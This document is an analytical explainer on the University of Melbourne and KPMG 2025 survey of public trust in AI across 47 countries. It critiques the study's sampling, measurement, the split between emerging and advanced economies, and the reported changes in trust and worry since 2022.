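# The University of Melbourne and KPMG's 2025 global study of trust in, attitudes to and use of AI

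## Who ran the study, and how did it measure trust in AI?

The 2025 global study of trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is a survey that researchers at the University of Melbourne ran with KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm. Between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, 48,340 adults in 47 countries filled in an online questionnaire. It asked how often they use AI, whether they trust it, what benefits and harms they expect from it, and how they think governments should regulate it. People with jobs were also asked about AI at work, and students about AI in their studies. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, found that 46 percent of people were willing to trust AI systems. How to interpret that figure depends on who answered and how the researchers defined trust.

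Nicole Gillespie, a professor of management who holds the Chair of Trust at Melbourne Business School, led the research with Steve Lockey, a senior research fellow at the school. Their co-authors were Tabi Ward, Alexandria Macdade and Gerard Hassed. The team posted the report in the university's repository on 29 April 2025.

The 2025 study was the fourth survey in a programme that began at the University of Queensland. The first, *Trust In Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and Curtis, 2020), covered only Australia. The programme surveyed five countries in 2021 and 17 in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The 2025 study covered 47 countries and repeated some of the 2022 questions word for word to measure change over time.

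### Funding and independence

KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the University of Melbourne paid for the 2025 study, partly through the Chair in Trust research partnership between the university and KPMG Australia. The lead author, Gillespie, already had a connection with the firm. KPMG's *Trust in artificial intelligence* (2023), a summary of the 2022 survey, gives her title at the University of Queensland as "KPMG Chair in Organizational Trust".

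According to Gillespie and colleagues, the university team conducted the research independently. KPMG likewise says the Melbourne researchers led the design, data collection, analysis and reporting. However, at least five of the 18 members of an advisory group that gave feedback at various stages had ties to KPMG, which funded the study. Gillespie and colleagues describe the group as including academics and industry experts. Three members, James Mabbott, David Rowlands and Sam Gloede, are listed as KPMG contacts on the report's last page, and two others, Richard Boele and Rita Fentener van Vlissingen, had been KPMG advisers to the 2020 survey.

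KPMG's funding gives little reason to doubt the survey's counts. If KPMG influenced the study, the influence would more likely show in the choice of questions and in the advice drawn from the answers. KPMG has a commercial interest in one of the study's subjects, the assurance of AI systems.

### Choosing the countries and the people

The researchers chose countries to represent every region of the world, include leaders in AI activity and readiness, and cover a range of scores on an index of responsible AI governance. For readiness, they relied mainly on the 2023 Government AI Readiness Index, which ranks 193 countries, and picked countries at or near the top for their region. They then used Stanford University's AI Index to find countries where investment or activity was growing quickly from a low base, such as South Africa, Mexico and Portugal.

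The resulting list leans toward countries where AI is already established. The International Monetary Fund classifies 30 of the 47 as advanced economies and 17 as emerging ones. Indonesia and Pakistan, two of the five most populous countries in the world, are missing, and Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa are the only African countries included. In the report, "emerging economies" means these 17 countries, a much narrower group than the developing world.

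Between 1,001 and 1,098 people in each country completed the survey. The market research company Dynata supplied the respondents from online panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to take surveys. The researchers matched each national sample to official statistics on gender, age and region to within 5 percent.

Matching makes a sample resemble the adult population in the respects that the researchers matched. It does not turn a panel into a random sample, in which every adult has a known chance of selection. For a random sample of 1,000 people, the usual 95 percent margin of error on a result near one half is

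1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031,

or about 3 percentage points either way. That formula allows for the luck of the draw and for nothing else. A panel adds the possibility that the people in it differ from everyone else, so 3 points is better read as a minimum for the uncertainty in any one country's figure.

### The questionnaire

Before launching the survey, the team ran two pilots, one with 751 people in the UK, the USA and Australia and one with 793 people in the USA and the UK. Pilot respondents read a definition of each new concept and judged whether the questions covered it. For the main survey, professional translators translated the English questionnaire into each country's main language or languages. Different translators then translated it back into English so that mistranslations would show up as differences between the two English versions. Respondents could choose to take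 the survey in English.

Back-translation works well for preventing errors of meaning, but it helps less with differences in how people use rating scales. People in some countries choose the agreeable end of a scale more readily than people in others, even when the translation is exact. The pilots could not reveal this either, because they took place only in English-speaking countries.

Respondents first gave personal details and then reported what they thought they knew about AI. They were next shown a definition of AI, which the team had adapted from one by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and everyday examples such as detecting credit card fraud and helping to diagnose disease. This order kept the definition from influencing people's reports of their own knowledge.

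At this point a random draw assigned each person to one of four use cases, and the questions about trust, risks, benefits and regulation then referred to that use case:

- generative AI, which produces text, images and other content in response to a user's prompt;
- healthcare AI, which doctors use to inform diagnosis and treatment;
- human resources AI, which managers use to inform hiring and promotion;
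- AI systems in general.

Random assignment should make the four groups alike on average, so a difference in trust between healthcare AI and human resources AI reflects the application rather than the people who were asked about it. However, each group is only a quarter of the sample, or about 12,000 people worldwide and about 250 in each country. At the country level, the margin of error by the formula above doubles to about 6 points.

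The overall trust figure is an average across all four groups, so it depends on which applications the team chose. It might well have been different if the team had asked about self-driving cars or facial recognition by the police instead of healthcare. The descriptions that people read beforehand may also have affected their answers. Respondents in the healthcare group read that such a system is "used to improve the diagnosis of disease", and those in the human resources group read that it helps to select "the most suitable applicants". Both phrases describe what the systems are for in a way that presumes they succeed.

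Finally, the team removed respondents who finished implausibly fast or failed the attention checks placed at two points in the survey. It also removed people who failed only one check but showed other signs of inattention, such as giving the same answer to item after item, writing nonsense in the open-ended boxes or contradicting earlier answers.

### Trust and perceived trustworthiness

Gillespie and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system because one has positive expectations of how it will operate. People make themselves vulnerable mainly by relying on the system's output or giving it information. The definition follows a long-standing one in research on trust between people and within organisations, and it separates trust from a favourable opinion. For example, a patient may believe that a diagnostic system is accurate but still be unwilling to share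 their medical history with it.

The study measures trust with seven items adapted from earlier work by Gillespie. Each begins "How willing are you to…", and the endings include "rely on information or content provided by an AI system", "share relevant information about yourself" and "trust AI systems". Respondents answer on a seven-point scale from completely unwilling to completely willing.

A separate nine-item scale measures perceived trustworthiness, the belief that AI systems deserve trust. Respondents rate how far they agree that, for example, most AI applications "produce output that is accurate" or "are safe and secure to use". The first item belongs to a group about technical ability and the second to a group about safe and ethical use. The authors say that scores for perceived trustworthiness are usually higher than scores for trust because agreeing with these statements poses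 no risk to the respondent.

The two scales are nonetheless closely related. Their correlation is 0.79 (1 would mean that they rise and fall in perfect step), which implies that they share about 62 percent of their variation. People also answered the items within each scale consistently. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency, ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 across all the survey's multi-item scales, and researchers commonly accept anything above 0.7. This shows that the items in a scale measure something in common, but not that people act on their answers, since the trust scale records what respondents say they are willing to do and the survey did not observe their behavior.

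### How an answer becomes a percentage

Most of the published results are percentages, which means that someone had to draw a line across the seven points. For trust, the authors drew it as follows:

| Answer | Counts as |
|---|---|
| Completely unwilling, unwilling, somewhat unwilling | Unwilling to trust |
| Neither willing nor unwilling | Ambivalent |
| Somewhat willing, mostly willing, completely willing | Willing to trust |

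The 46 percent who "trust AI" thus include everyone who was only slightly willing. The authors call everyone else "wary", from people who chose the neutral midpoint to those who were completely unwilling. Perceived trustworthiness is counted in the same way, so answering "somewhat agree" is enough to count as seeing AI as trustworthy.

A percentage of this kind is easy to read but loses information, so it helps to look at the average scores too. The average trust score was between 3.9 and 4.0 for generative AI, human resources AI and AI in general, and 4.3 for healthcare AI, on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral. Those averages fit a public that is undecided on balance, a milder picture than "46 percent trust" or "54 percent are wary" suggests. The authors give the cut-offs for the percentages as answer labels and do not explain how they classified a person whose seven answers averaged,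 say, 4.4.

Gillespie and colleagues called a difference between countries or groups meaningful only if it met two criteria. It had to be statistically significant at p < .001, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand times. With 48,000 respondents, even trivial differences can pass that test, so they also required an effect size (partial eta-squared) of at least .03. This means, roughly, that a person's country or group had to account for at least 3 percent of the variation in answers. By the benchmarks they cite, .01 is a small effect and .06 a medium one, so the differences they call meaningful can still be modest.

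### Gaps in the samples

In eight countries (China, Egypt, Greece, Israel, Lithuania, Portugal, Slovenia and Türkiye), the team could not find enough people over 65 to match the population. In their online summary of the method, Gillespie and colleagues call this a slight under-representation. That is fair for Egypt, where over-65s made up 5 percent of the sample and 9 percent of the population, but it is hard to call the gap slight in Slovenia (11 and 27 percent) or Greece (16 and 27 percent). Costa Rica is not on the list, though only 1 percent of its sample was over 65, compared with 14 percent of Colombia's and 16 percent of Chile's.

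Respondents in China, Egypt and Nigeria were also more likely to live in urban areas than their compatriots, and the team found no reliable location data for Slovenia and the United Arab Emirates. The distortion was largest for education, which the team did not use as a matching criterion. The share of graduates was broadly right in most advanced economies but tended to be too high in emerging ones. In India, 87 percent of respondents had a university degree, as did 82 percent in Egypt and 78 percent in Nigeria, compared with 31 percent in Germany.

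Younger people, graduates and people with higher incomes reported more trust in AI throughout the study, so a sample with too many of them will overstate a country's trust. The overstatement will tend to be greatest in the emerging economies.

The authors tested for this problem by comparing the countries, and the two economic groups, again while controlling for age and education. This estimates how much the groups would still differ if their members were alike in age and education. The pattern of results did not change, which is good evidence that the gap in trust between emerging and advanced economies is not due only to differences in age and education.

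The check applies to differences between groups and does not adjust the published percentages for each country. It is also less informative where a sample includes very few people of a particular kind. Only about 1 percent of the Indian sample, some ten people, had no more than a lower secondary education, and all ten had joined an online survey panel. Adjusting for age and education cannot remove the other differences between people who join such panels and people who don't. Panel members have internet access and are comfortable answering questionnaires online, and the authors acknowledge that in emerging economies such people tend to be more urban and more affluent than the general population. These differences probably affect the results of a survey about attitudes to a digital technology.

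Many pollsters correct for known gaps in their samples by weighting, or counting the answers of under-represented people more heavily. Gillespie and colleagues describe no weighting of any kind. The plain average of the 47 national trust percentages is 45.8, which rounds to the published 46 and suggests that they did not weight by population either. The global figure is therefore an average of countries, in which Estonia, with fewer than 1.5 million people, counts as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Weighting by population would have produced a figure well above 46 percent, because India and China are among the most trusting countries in the study.

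## How many people trust AI, and how do they use it?

Forty-six percent of people were willing to trust AI, 35 percent were unwilling and 19 percent were ambivalent. Gillespie and colleagues combine the last two groups when they describe 54 percent of people as "wary". The word fits the unwilling group better than the ambivalent group, who answered "neither willing nor unwilling".

The University of Melbourne's press release for the study, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, overstates distrust. It begins with the claim that more than half of people are "unwilling to trust AI", but the study found that 35 percent are unwilling and 46 percent are willing. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) accurately report in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, a web summary of the results, that less than half of people are willing to trust AI systems.

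### What people trust and what worries them

People were more willing to trust AI in healthcare than in general or in the other two applications. Among people who answered about healthcare AI, 52 percent were willing to trust it, compared with 45 percent for AI in general, 44 percent for generative AI and 42 percent for human resources AI. Healthcare AI was the most trusted of the four in 42 of the 47 countries. Gillespie and colleagues suggest this is because people see a direct benefit in better diagnosis and already trust doctors. Even with healthcare AI, more people were willing to share information with the system (57 percent) than to rely on its output (48 percent), perhaps because patients are used to telling doctors about themselves.

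People also had more confidence in AI's abilities than in its safety. On average, 65 percent agreed that AI systems are technically capable, for example at producing accurate output, while 52 percent agreed that they are safe and ethical to use. The gap appeared both in countries with high trust and in countries with low trust. In Egypt, 83 percent considered AI accurate and helpful, and 72 percent considered it safe and secure. In Finland, about half considered it accurate and helpful, and about a third considered it safe and secure.

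Part of the gap between acceptance of AI (72 percent) and trust in it (46 percent) comes from how the researchers counted the middle answers. When asked how far they accept or approve of the use of AI, 33 percent of people chose one of the top two answers, "highly" or "completely", and another 39 percent chose the middle answer, "moderately". The researchers counted both groups as accepting AI, but on the trust scale they counted the middle answer as wary. The two midpoints differ slightly in meaning, since people who accept something moderately still accept it. But comparing the two totals exaggerates how far people approve of a technology they would not rely on.

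Many people must have had mixed feelings about AI, since 68 percent felt at least moderately optimistic, 61 percent worried and 60 percent excited. Forty-two percent said the benefits outweigh the risks, 32 percent said the opposite and 26 percent saw them as balanced. In every country, fewer than half of respondents thought the risks were greater. Cybersecurity was the most common concern (85 percent), followed by the loss of human contact (83 percent). Fewer people were concerned about the environment (69 percent) or about bias and unfair treatment (68 percent).

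Gillespie and colleagues also write that 73 percent of people have experienced or observed benefits from AI and that 43 percent have experienced or observed harms. The team asked only people who had experience with the AI application in question, about 37 percent of the whole sample. This was 59 percent of the group answering about AI in general, 50 percent for generative AI, 21 percent for human resources AI and 18 percent for healthcare AI. The two figures also match the simple averages across a list of twelve benefits and a list of thirteen harms. The share of those asked who had experienced or observed at least one harm must be higher than 43 percent, because 55 percent reported a loss of human contact.

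### An average of countries

Two countries from opposite ends of the ranking show how much it can matter that the 46 percent is an average of countries and not of people. In India 76 percent were willing to trust AI, and in Finland 25 percent. Their plain average is

(76 + 25) / 2 = 50.5 percent.

India has about 1,450 million people and Finland about 5.6 million. Weighting by population gives

(1,450 × 76 + 5.6 × 25) / 1,455.6 ≈ 75.8 percent.

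This arithmetic is illustrative, not an estimate, but anyone who averages all 47 countries faces the same choice. Weighting also has a drawback, because it would make the global figure depend heavily on India and China, and the Indian sample consisted mostly of graduates.

The mix of countries also affects the overall trust figure. Advanced economies, where trust was much lower, made up almost two-thirds of the countries surveyed. If advanced and emerging economies had been weighted equally, the figure would have been about 48 percent.

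### Emerging and advanced economies

The divide between the two groups of economies is the largest pattern in the study, and it extends well beyond trust.

| Share of respondents (percent) | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to trust AI | 39 | 57 |
| See AI as trustworthy | 52 | 69 |
| Accept AI at least moderately | 65 | 84 |
| Use AI regularly | 58 | 80 |
| Have some AI training | 32 | 50 |
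| Feel optimistic about AI | 61 | 82 |
| Feel worried about AI | 64 | 56 |
| Are concerned about its risks | 79 | 78 |

Trust was higher in some advanced economies than in some emerging ones. Among emerging economies, the share of people willing to trust AI ranged from 41 percent in Poland to 79 percent in Nigeria. Norway, Spain, Israel and Singapore were the only advanced economies where more than half were willing. Over half of Hungarians were willing to trust AI, but only 50 percent used it regularly, compared with 92 percent of respondents in India and Nigeria.

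Across the whole sample, trust in AI and regular use both rose with income. Of people with high incomes, 69 percent were willing to trust AI and 88 percent used it regularly, compared with 45 and 66 percent of those with middle incomes and 32 and 47 percent of those with low incomes. Of people with some AI training, 60 percent were willing to trust AI and 90 percent used it regularly, compared with 37 and 49 percent of people without any. Age differences were larger for use than for trust. Among 18- to 34-year-olds, 84 percent used AI regularly and 51 percent were willing to trust it, compared with 44 and 38 percent of people aged 55 and over. Men and women did not differ on any of the main measures.

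These comparisons pool all 47 countries, and Gillespie and colleagues report testing them with one-way analyses, which compare groups on one characteristic at a time. The average respondent was 35 in Saudi Arabia and 53 in Japan, so some of the difference between young and old probably reflects differences between countries. For income, respondents placed their household on a scale from 1 (lowest income group) to 10 (highest) instead of reporting an amount, and the researchers counted 8 to 10 as high. Anyone who tends to pick high numbers on rating scales will therefore look both richer and more trusting than they are.

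### Why is trust higher in emerging economies?

Gillespie and colleagues think that people in emerging economies trust AI more because they gain more from it. AI can provide information or medical expertise where professionals are scarce, and help people overcome barriers of language, skills and contacts. Consistent with this, 82 percent of the people asked about their own experience in emerging economies reported benefits, compared with 65 percent in advanced ones. The gap was widest for increased fairness (66 against 43 percent). The researchers add that the higher trust is not "blind optimism", because people in emerging economies also reported slightly more harm. For example, 46 percent had experienced or observed job losses due to AI, compared with 34 percent in advanced economies.

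The same people reported both their trust in AI and its benefits, in the same questionnaire. Those who already trust AI may be quicker to credit it with an improvement. To separate actual benefits from this effect, a researcher would need an outside measure of what AI has done for people in each country.

Part of the gap could instead come from who answered the survey. The pattern held when the team controlled for age and education, but they reported no control for income, which was more strongly associated with trust than either. Online panels in emerging economies lean towards the affluent, so controlling for income might have narrowed the gap, though the adjustment would have been rough because respondents placed themselves on the income scale.

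Another possible explanation is that people in different countries answer surveys differently. A "response style" is a habit of choosing certain answers whatever the question, such as agreeing with most statements (acquiescence) or preferring the ends of a scale to the middle. Harzing (2017), in *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?*, summarised her study of these habits in 26 countries. Japanese respondents agreed least readily and chose the middle of the scale most often. People in Northern and Western Europe also agreed less readily than people in Southern Europe and most of Latin America. Harzing and her colleagues later found that using a seven-point scale instead of a five-point one did very little to reduce national differences in readiness to agree, but that asking people to rank options removed them. In the 2025 study, Gillespie and colleagues measured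 trust with ratings on a seven-point scale.

Small habits in how people answer survey questions can change the trust figure a lot, because an answer one step above the midpoint counts as trusting. About 19 percent of respondents worldwide were in the neutral category. If all of them had answered one step higher, "somewhat willing", the trust figure would have risen by 19 points, slightly more than the gap between emerging and advanced economies. No real habit is likely to be that strong, but a weaker one could still account for several points.

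A link between attitudes and development has weakened under this kind of scrutiny before. Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024), in *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*, reanalysed a survey in which people in 45 countries rated their experiences of love. The original analysis had found that ratings rose with a country's level of human development and then fell at the top. When Ulitzsch and colleagues fitted a model that let respondents' preference for the ends of the scale vary by country, the standardised coefficient for this curve shrank from −0.29 to −0.14, and the data no longer ruled out zero. Love is a very different subject from AI, and they adjusted for only one response style, but they recommend that anyone comparing countries on rating scales check whether the findings survive such adjustments. Gillespie and colleagues report no such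 check.

India had the second-highest trust in the study, but this result calls for particular caution. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), an earlier survey of attitudes to AI in eight countries, warned that Indian survey panels are well known in the industry for social desirability bias, a tendency to give the answers that seem most acceptable. It advised readers to consider this bias when interpreting Indian optimism about AI.

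Even so, response styles explain the ranking poorly outside India and Japan. Harzing found that Chinese respondents showed only medium acquiescence and preferred the middle of the scale, yet 68 percent of respondents in China were willing to trust AI. Most Latin American countries scored high on acquiescence, but fewer than half of respondents in Argentina, Chile and Colombia were willing to trust AI. Norway and Finland are both in the region where people agree least readily, but their levels of trust differ widely. Respondents' age and education also count against the explanation. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of attitudes to family and gender roles in Europe, reports that acquiescence is more common among older and less educated people, whereas the samples in emerging economies were young and highly educated.

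The 2025 study's answers about worry are good evidence that respondents in emerging economies were not simply agreeing with every statement. If they had been, they would have reported more worry as well as more trust. Instead, they reported less worry than respondents in advanced economies (56 percent against 64) and about the same concern about risks. The answers are weaker evidence against a wish to sound positive about technology, which would raise trust and lower worry together. But such a wish should also have lowered concern about risks.

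People in emerging economies probably trust AI more than people in advanced economies, but the size of the gap, 18 points, is much less certain. Affluent online samples and differences in how people answer surveys may both have widened it.

### Using AI without trusting it

Two-thirds of respondents (66 percent) said they intentionally used AI tools regularly. The researchers define regular use loosely, to include the 21 percent who used AI daily, the 17 percent who used it weekly, the 13 percent who used it monthly and the 15 percent who used it only every few months. More people used AI regularly than were willing to trust it. Since 66 percent used it regularly and 54 percent were not willing to trust it, at least 20 percent must have been in both groups, because the two shares add up to 120 percent. In Finland, where 55 percent used AI regularly and 25 percent were willing to trust it,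 the overlap was at least 30 percent.

The comparison between trust and use is slightly uneven, because three-quarters of respondents answered the trust questions about something other than generative AI, the kind of tool most people choose to use. But trust in generative AI was 44 percent, so this makes little difference. People also need little trust to ask a chatbot for a recipe or a first draft, especially if they think AI is competent and doubt only its safety.

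Few people who never used AI at work said distrust was the reason. Of the 32,352 workers surveyed, 58 percent used AI regularly at work and 27 percent never did. Among those who never did, 58 percent said AI tools were not helpful, required or used in their work, and 12 percent said they did not trust the tools.

A statistical analysis of employees in organisations that use AI supports this. Trust in AI at work correlated moderately with how often people used it (0.46), but when Gillespie and colleagues estimated the contributions of several factors together, the coefficient for trust was only 0.05, compared with 0.46 for AI literacy. Among employees who were alike in the other respects measured, those with more trust used AI hardly more often, while those who knew more about AI used it considerably more. The data come from a single point in time, so they cannot show what causes what, but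 the result fits poorly with the researchers' statement that trust "underpins" the sustained adoption of AI.

### Careless use at work and in education

Employees who used AI were mostly positive about it, and 67 percent of those in organisations with AI said it had made work more efficient. But many also admitted to using it carelessly: 48 percent had put company information into a public AI tool, 66 percent had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and 56 percent had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Each of these last three figures includes people who answered "rarely".

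| Employees who use AI (percent) | Never | Rarely | Sometimes or more often | Total who had ever done it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put company information into a public AI tool | 52 | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| Relied on AI output without evaluating it | 34 | 24 | 42 | 66 |
| Made mistakes in their work due to AI | 44 | 25 | 31 | 56 |
| Put less effort into work because of AI | 28 | 21 | 51 | 72 |

Thirty-one percent made mistakes at least sometimes, a little over half the headline figure. The "rarely" answers matter more for some acts than for others. A single upload of customer records can do serious damage, so a security manager could reasonably worry about the 48 percent figure. Rare mistakes, however, are normal in any work, and the survey did not ask whether people made fewer before they had AI.

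The percentages also leave out employees who do not use AI. If everyone who used AI at work was asked these questions, about 35 percent of all employees (48 percent of the 73 percent who used AI) had put company information into a public tool. But Gillespie and colleagues point out that people may have hidden some of what they did, even in an anonymous survey.

Employees were more likely to report uploading sensitive or copyrighted material, or similar breaches, if their organisation had banned generative AI (67 percent) or had a policy to guide its use (56 percent) than if it had no policy (33 percent). Gillespie and colleagues infer that bans may be ineffective. It is just as possible that organisations write rules after discovering a problem, or that employees without a policy had fewer rules to break and so fewer breaches to report.

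The results for training were also mixed. Employees with AI training were more likely than others to report careless or inappropriate use (63 percent against 46 percent), and a difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often people used AI. But trained employees were also more likely to say that they regularly evaluated AI's output and considered its limitations (53 percent against 40 percent). Employees who trusted AI more tended to do less of this checking (a coefficient of −0.24 in an analysis of several factors together).

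Students used AI more than employees did, and less carefully. Of the 2,499 students surveyed, most of them in tertiary education, 83 percent used AI regularly in their studies. Among those who used AI, 76 percent had relied on its output without evaluating it (49 percent at least sometimes), and 65 percent had made mistakes because of it (39 percent at least sometimes). The team did not compare students across countries because each country had too few students, from 28 in Switzerland to 115 in Nigeria.

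## Did trust fall and worry rise after ChatGPT?

In the 17 countries that the research team surveyed twice, people became less willing to rely on AI and more worried about it, even as many more of them used it at work. The first of the two surveys took place in late 2022, just before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. The second was the 2025 study, whose charts carry the label "2024" because data collection began in November of that year. Gillespie and colleagues report these averages:

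| Average of 17 countries (percent) | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to rely on AI systems | 52 | 43 |
| See AI systems as trustworthy | 63 | 56 |
| Think the benefits outweigh the risks | 50 | 41 |
| Feel worried about AI | 49 | 62 |
| Employees who use AI at work | 54 | 67 |
| Employees who say their organisation uses AI | 34 | 71 |

### Where attitudes changed most

Willingness to rely on AI fell in 12 of the 17 countries and rose in none. The largest fall was in Japan, where the share of people willing to rely on AI dropped from 43 to 21 percent. In Brazil, that share fell from 67 to 53 percent, the share who felt worried rose from 49 to 75 percent, and the share who thought the benefits outweighed the risks fell from 71 to 44 percent.

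Worry rose in 15 countries. The clearest exception was China, where average worry fell from 2.6 to 2.4 on a five-point scale. But Chinese respondents also became less willing to rely on AI (from 5.3 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale), so lower worry did not go with higher trust. Excitement fell in 11 countries, most of all in France, where it dropped from 58 to 35 percent. It rose only in South Korea, from 57 to 75 percent.

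The perceived benefits of AI stayed the same in most countries, while concern about its risks increased in nine. In the Netherlands, for example, the share of people who were concerned rose from 67 percent in 2022 to 85 percent in 2024. Support for regulation was stable throughout.

### How large was the fall in trust?

Average willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.3 to 4.0 on the seven-point scale, and the share of people counted as willing fell from 52 to 43 percent. The second fall sounds much larger, but both figures summarize the same answers. Suppose 30 out of 100 people each move down the scale by one point. The average falls by 0.3. If nine of them move from "somewhat willing" to the neutral midpoint, and the other 21 moves don't change who counts as willing, the share counted as willing falls by nine percentage points.

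Nine is about what one would expect when an average lies so close to the cut-off, because many people's scores are then just above it. Suppose that individual scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.35 points, an assumed value that fits the published percentages. Near its centre, the curve has a height of about 0.4/1.35, so a shift of 0.3 points carries

0.3 × 0.4 / 1.35 ≈ 0.09,

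or 9 percent of people, across the line. The same shift would move fewer people in a country where nearly everyone was far from the cut-off.

Gillespie and colleagues also applied a looser test to changes over time than to differences between countries. They dropped the minimum effect size (a partial eta-squared of .03) and required only statistical significance, on the grounds that even a small shift can reveal a trend when it runs through a whole population. With the same assumed spread, the fall in reliance is 0.3/1.35 ≈ 0.22 standard deviations. For two samples of equal size, that gives an effect size of

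0.22² / (0.22² + 4) ≈ .012,

well below .03. A country would need a fall of nearly half a point to reach the stricter standard, and only Japan (0.7), Brazil (0.6) and Germany (0.6) had one.

The looser test is defensible because a change of this size in two years matters if it is real, and chance is a poor explanation for 12 falls and no rises. But the decline is not comparable in size to differences between countries, such as the 2-point gap between India and Finland on the trust scale.

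The rise in worry was larger relative to the spread of answers, though the report contains two different figures for average worry in 2022. In the main text, Gillespie and colleagues give 2.4 on the five-point scale, which implies a rise of 0.6 by 2024. In the appendix, they give 2.6. The 17 country figures in the appendix average 2.62 for 2022 and 2.95 for 2024, so 2.6 is almost certainly correct and the rise was about 0.3. The percentage of people who were worried, which rose from 49% to 62%, does not depend on which average is right.

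### How comparable are the two surveys?

The comparison is a repeated cross-section, meaning that the team put the same questions to different people at each date. It can show that a population's average has moved, but not whether or how any individual's view changed. The sampling method was the same both times, but the people who join online panels may have changed in ways that matching on age, gender and region does not correct.

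The team did not ask about generative AI in 2022, so the comparison of public attitudes covers only AI in general, healthcare AI and human resources AI. It therefore includes only about three-quarters of the 2024 respondents, or about 750 people per country. With samples of this size, the margin of error on a single country's change between 2022 and 2024 is at least 5 percentage points, and the falls in Japan and Brazil are far larger than that.

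The researchers had also added or removed items on some scales, so they recalculated those scores from the items that were the same or "substantively similar" at both dates. A slight change in wording could affect answers in all 17 countries, so agreement between countries does not rule out wording as a cause. However, a general tendency to give lower answers at the later date cannot explain the results, because it would have reduced worry as well as trust.

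The figures for adoption at work are harder to compare. In 2022, employees answered "yes", "no" or "don't know" when asked whether their organisation used AI. In 2024 they rated how far it used AI, from "not at all" to "to a very large extent", and the researchers counted even "to a small extent" as use. An employee who knew of one minor application might have said "don't know" in 2022 and "to a small extent" in 2024.

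In 2022, more employees said they used AI at work (54 percent) than said their organisation did (34 percent), which is a sign of this problem. By 2024, slightly more reported use by their organisation (71 percent) than their own use (67 percent). Some people in 2022 may have used AI tools without their employer's involvement, but the new question format probably accounts for part of the 37-point rise in reported use by organisations. The question about employees' own use also changed slightly, and the researchers compared any use rather than regular use. That is why the 2024 figure is 67 percent, while 58 percent of employees across all 47 countries use AI regularly.

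### Why the "wary" headlines point the other way

Taken alone, the headline figures of the two reports suggest that trust rose. In KPMG's 2023 summary of the 2022 survey, 61 percent of people were wary of trusting AI, and the equivalent figure in the 2025 study is 54 percent.

The 2022 and 2025 figures cover different groups of countries. In the 2022 survey, four of the 17 countries, or 24 percent, were emerging economies (Brazil, China, India and South Africa). In the 2025 study, 17 of the 47 countries, or 36 percent, were emerging economies. Trust is higher in these economies, so including a larger proportion of them lowers the average share of wary people even if nobody changes their mind. The 2025 figure also includes answers about generative AI.

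The measures also differ. If 61 percent of people were wary of trusting AI in 2022, then 39 percent were willing to trust it, but Gillespie and colleagues now report that 52 percent were willing to rely on it that year. Both figures come from the same survey of the same 17 countries, so the 13-point gap must come from the questions, applications or cut-offs used. Reliance is only one part of the trust scale, which also covers sharing information. Measured the same way each time, the share of people not willing to rely on AI rose from 48 to 57 percent.

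### Did using AI teach people its limits?

Gillespie and colleagues think trust fell because people gained experience with AI. As more of them used it, especially generative AI, they discovered its weaknesses as well as its strengths and became more careful about relying on it. The researchers give the example of "hallucinations", false statements that an AI system presents as fact. They call the change among employees "a healthy recalibration".

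Some of the evidence suggests that people found AI less accurate than they expected. In the 2025 study, 54 percent of people with experience of the application they were asked about had experienced or observed inaccurate outcomes. Belief in AI's trustworthiness also fell, which is consistent with this explanation.

But the comparison does not cover chatbots separately. Two of its three applications are healthcare AI and human resources AI, and only 18 and 21 percent of the people asked about them in the 2025 study had used or otherwise experienced them. A user who catches ChatGPT inventing a reference may well think less of AI in general, but it is less clear why that user would lose trust in a system that helps doctors read scans. If experience with chatbots caused the decline, trust should have fallen most for AI in general. The published results combine all three applications, so readers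 cannot use them to check this.

The country figures allow another check. If greater use lowered trust, trust should have fallen most where use grew most.

| Country | Employees using AI at work (percent) | Willingness to rely on AI (1–7) | Trust in AI at work (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA | 37 → 66 | 4.2 → 3.9 | 4.1 → 4.2 |
| UK | 37 → 60 | 4.1 → 3.7 | 4.1 → 4.0 |
| South Korea | 51 → 67 | 4.1 → 4.1 | 4.3 → 4.1 |
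| Germany | 41 → 50 | 4.2 → 3.6 | 4.2 → 4.0 |
| Brazil | 77 → 85 | 5.0 → 4.4 | 5.2 → 4.7 |
| Japan | 49 → 51 | 4.0 → 3.3 | 4.2 → 3.6 |
| Finland | 56 → 57 | 3.4 → 3.4 | 3.9 → 3.6 |

It did not. Across all 17 countries, the correlation between growth in employees' use of AI and the fall in willingness to rely on it is −0.01, or practically zero. For trust in AI at work, where use and trust concern the same setting, the correlation is −0.75: trust fell least where use grew most. Without the two most extreme countries, Japan and the USA, it is still −0.62. (These correlations are calculated from the rounded country figures in the report's appendix.)

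Seventeen national averages cannot show how individuals' trust changed. Heavy users may have lost trust in every country while other people's views changed for different reasons. The countries where use grew most, including Australia, Canada, the UK and the USA, also started with fairly low trust in AI at work, so it had less room to fall. People may also take up AI more readily where trust falls less, which would produce the same pattern with cause and effect reversed. Still, the pattern is the opposite of what we would expect if the researchers' explanation were right.

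Japan fits that explanation especially poorly. Willingness to rely on AI fell sharply there, and further than anywhere else, although employees' use hardly grew. Japanese respondents also rated AI's trustworthiness, which includes its accuracy and safety, almost the same in 2024 (4.4) as in 2022 (4.5).

There is also little sign that people felt they had learned much about AI. Their average self-rated knowledge was 2.6 on a five-point scale in both 2022 and 2024, and the share unaware that social media platforms use AI went from 44 to 46 percent. These measures are imperfect, since people can learn that chatbots make mistakes without feeling better informed about AI in general. In Estonia and Brazil, where self-rated knowledge rose most, average worry rose by 0.6 points, about twice the overall increase. But willingness to rely on AI fell sharply in Brazil and hardly at all in Estonia. Learning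 about AI may therefore explain the rise in worry better than the fall in trust.

### Other explanations

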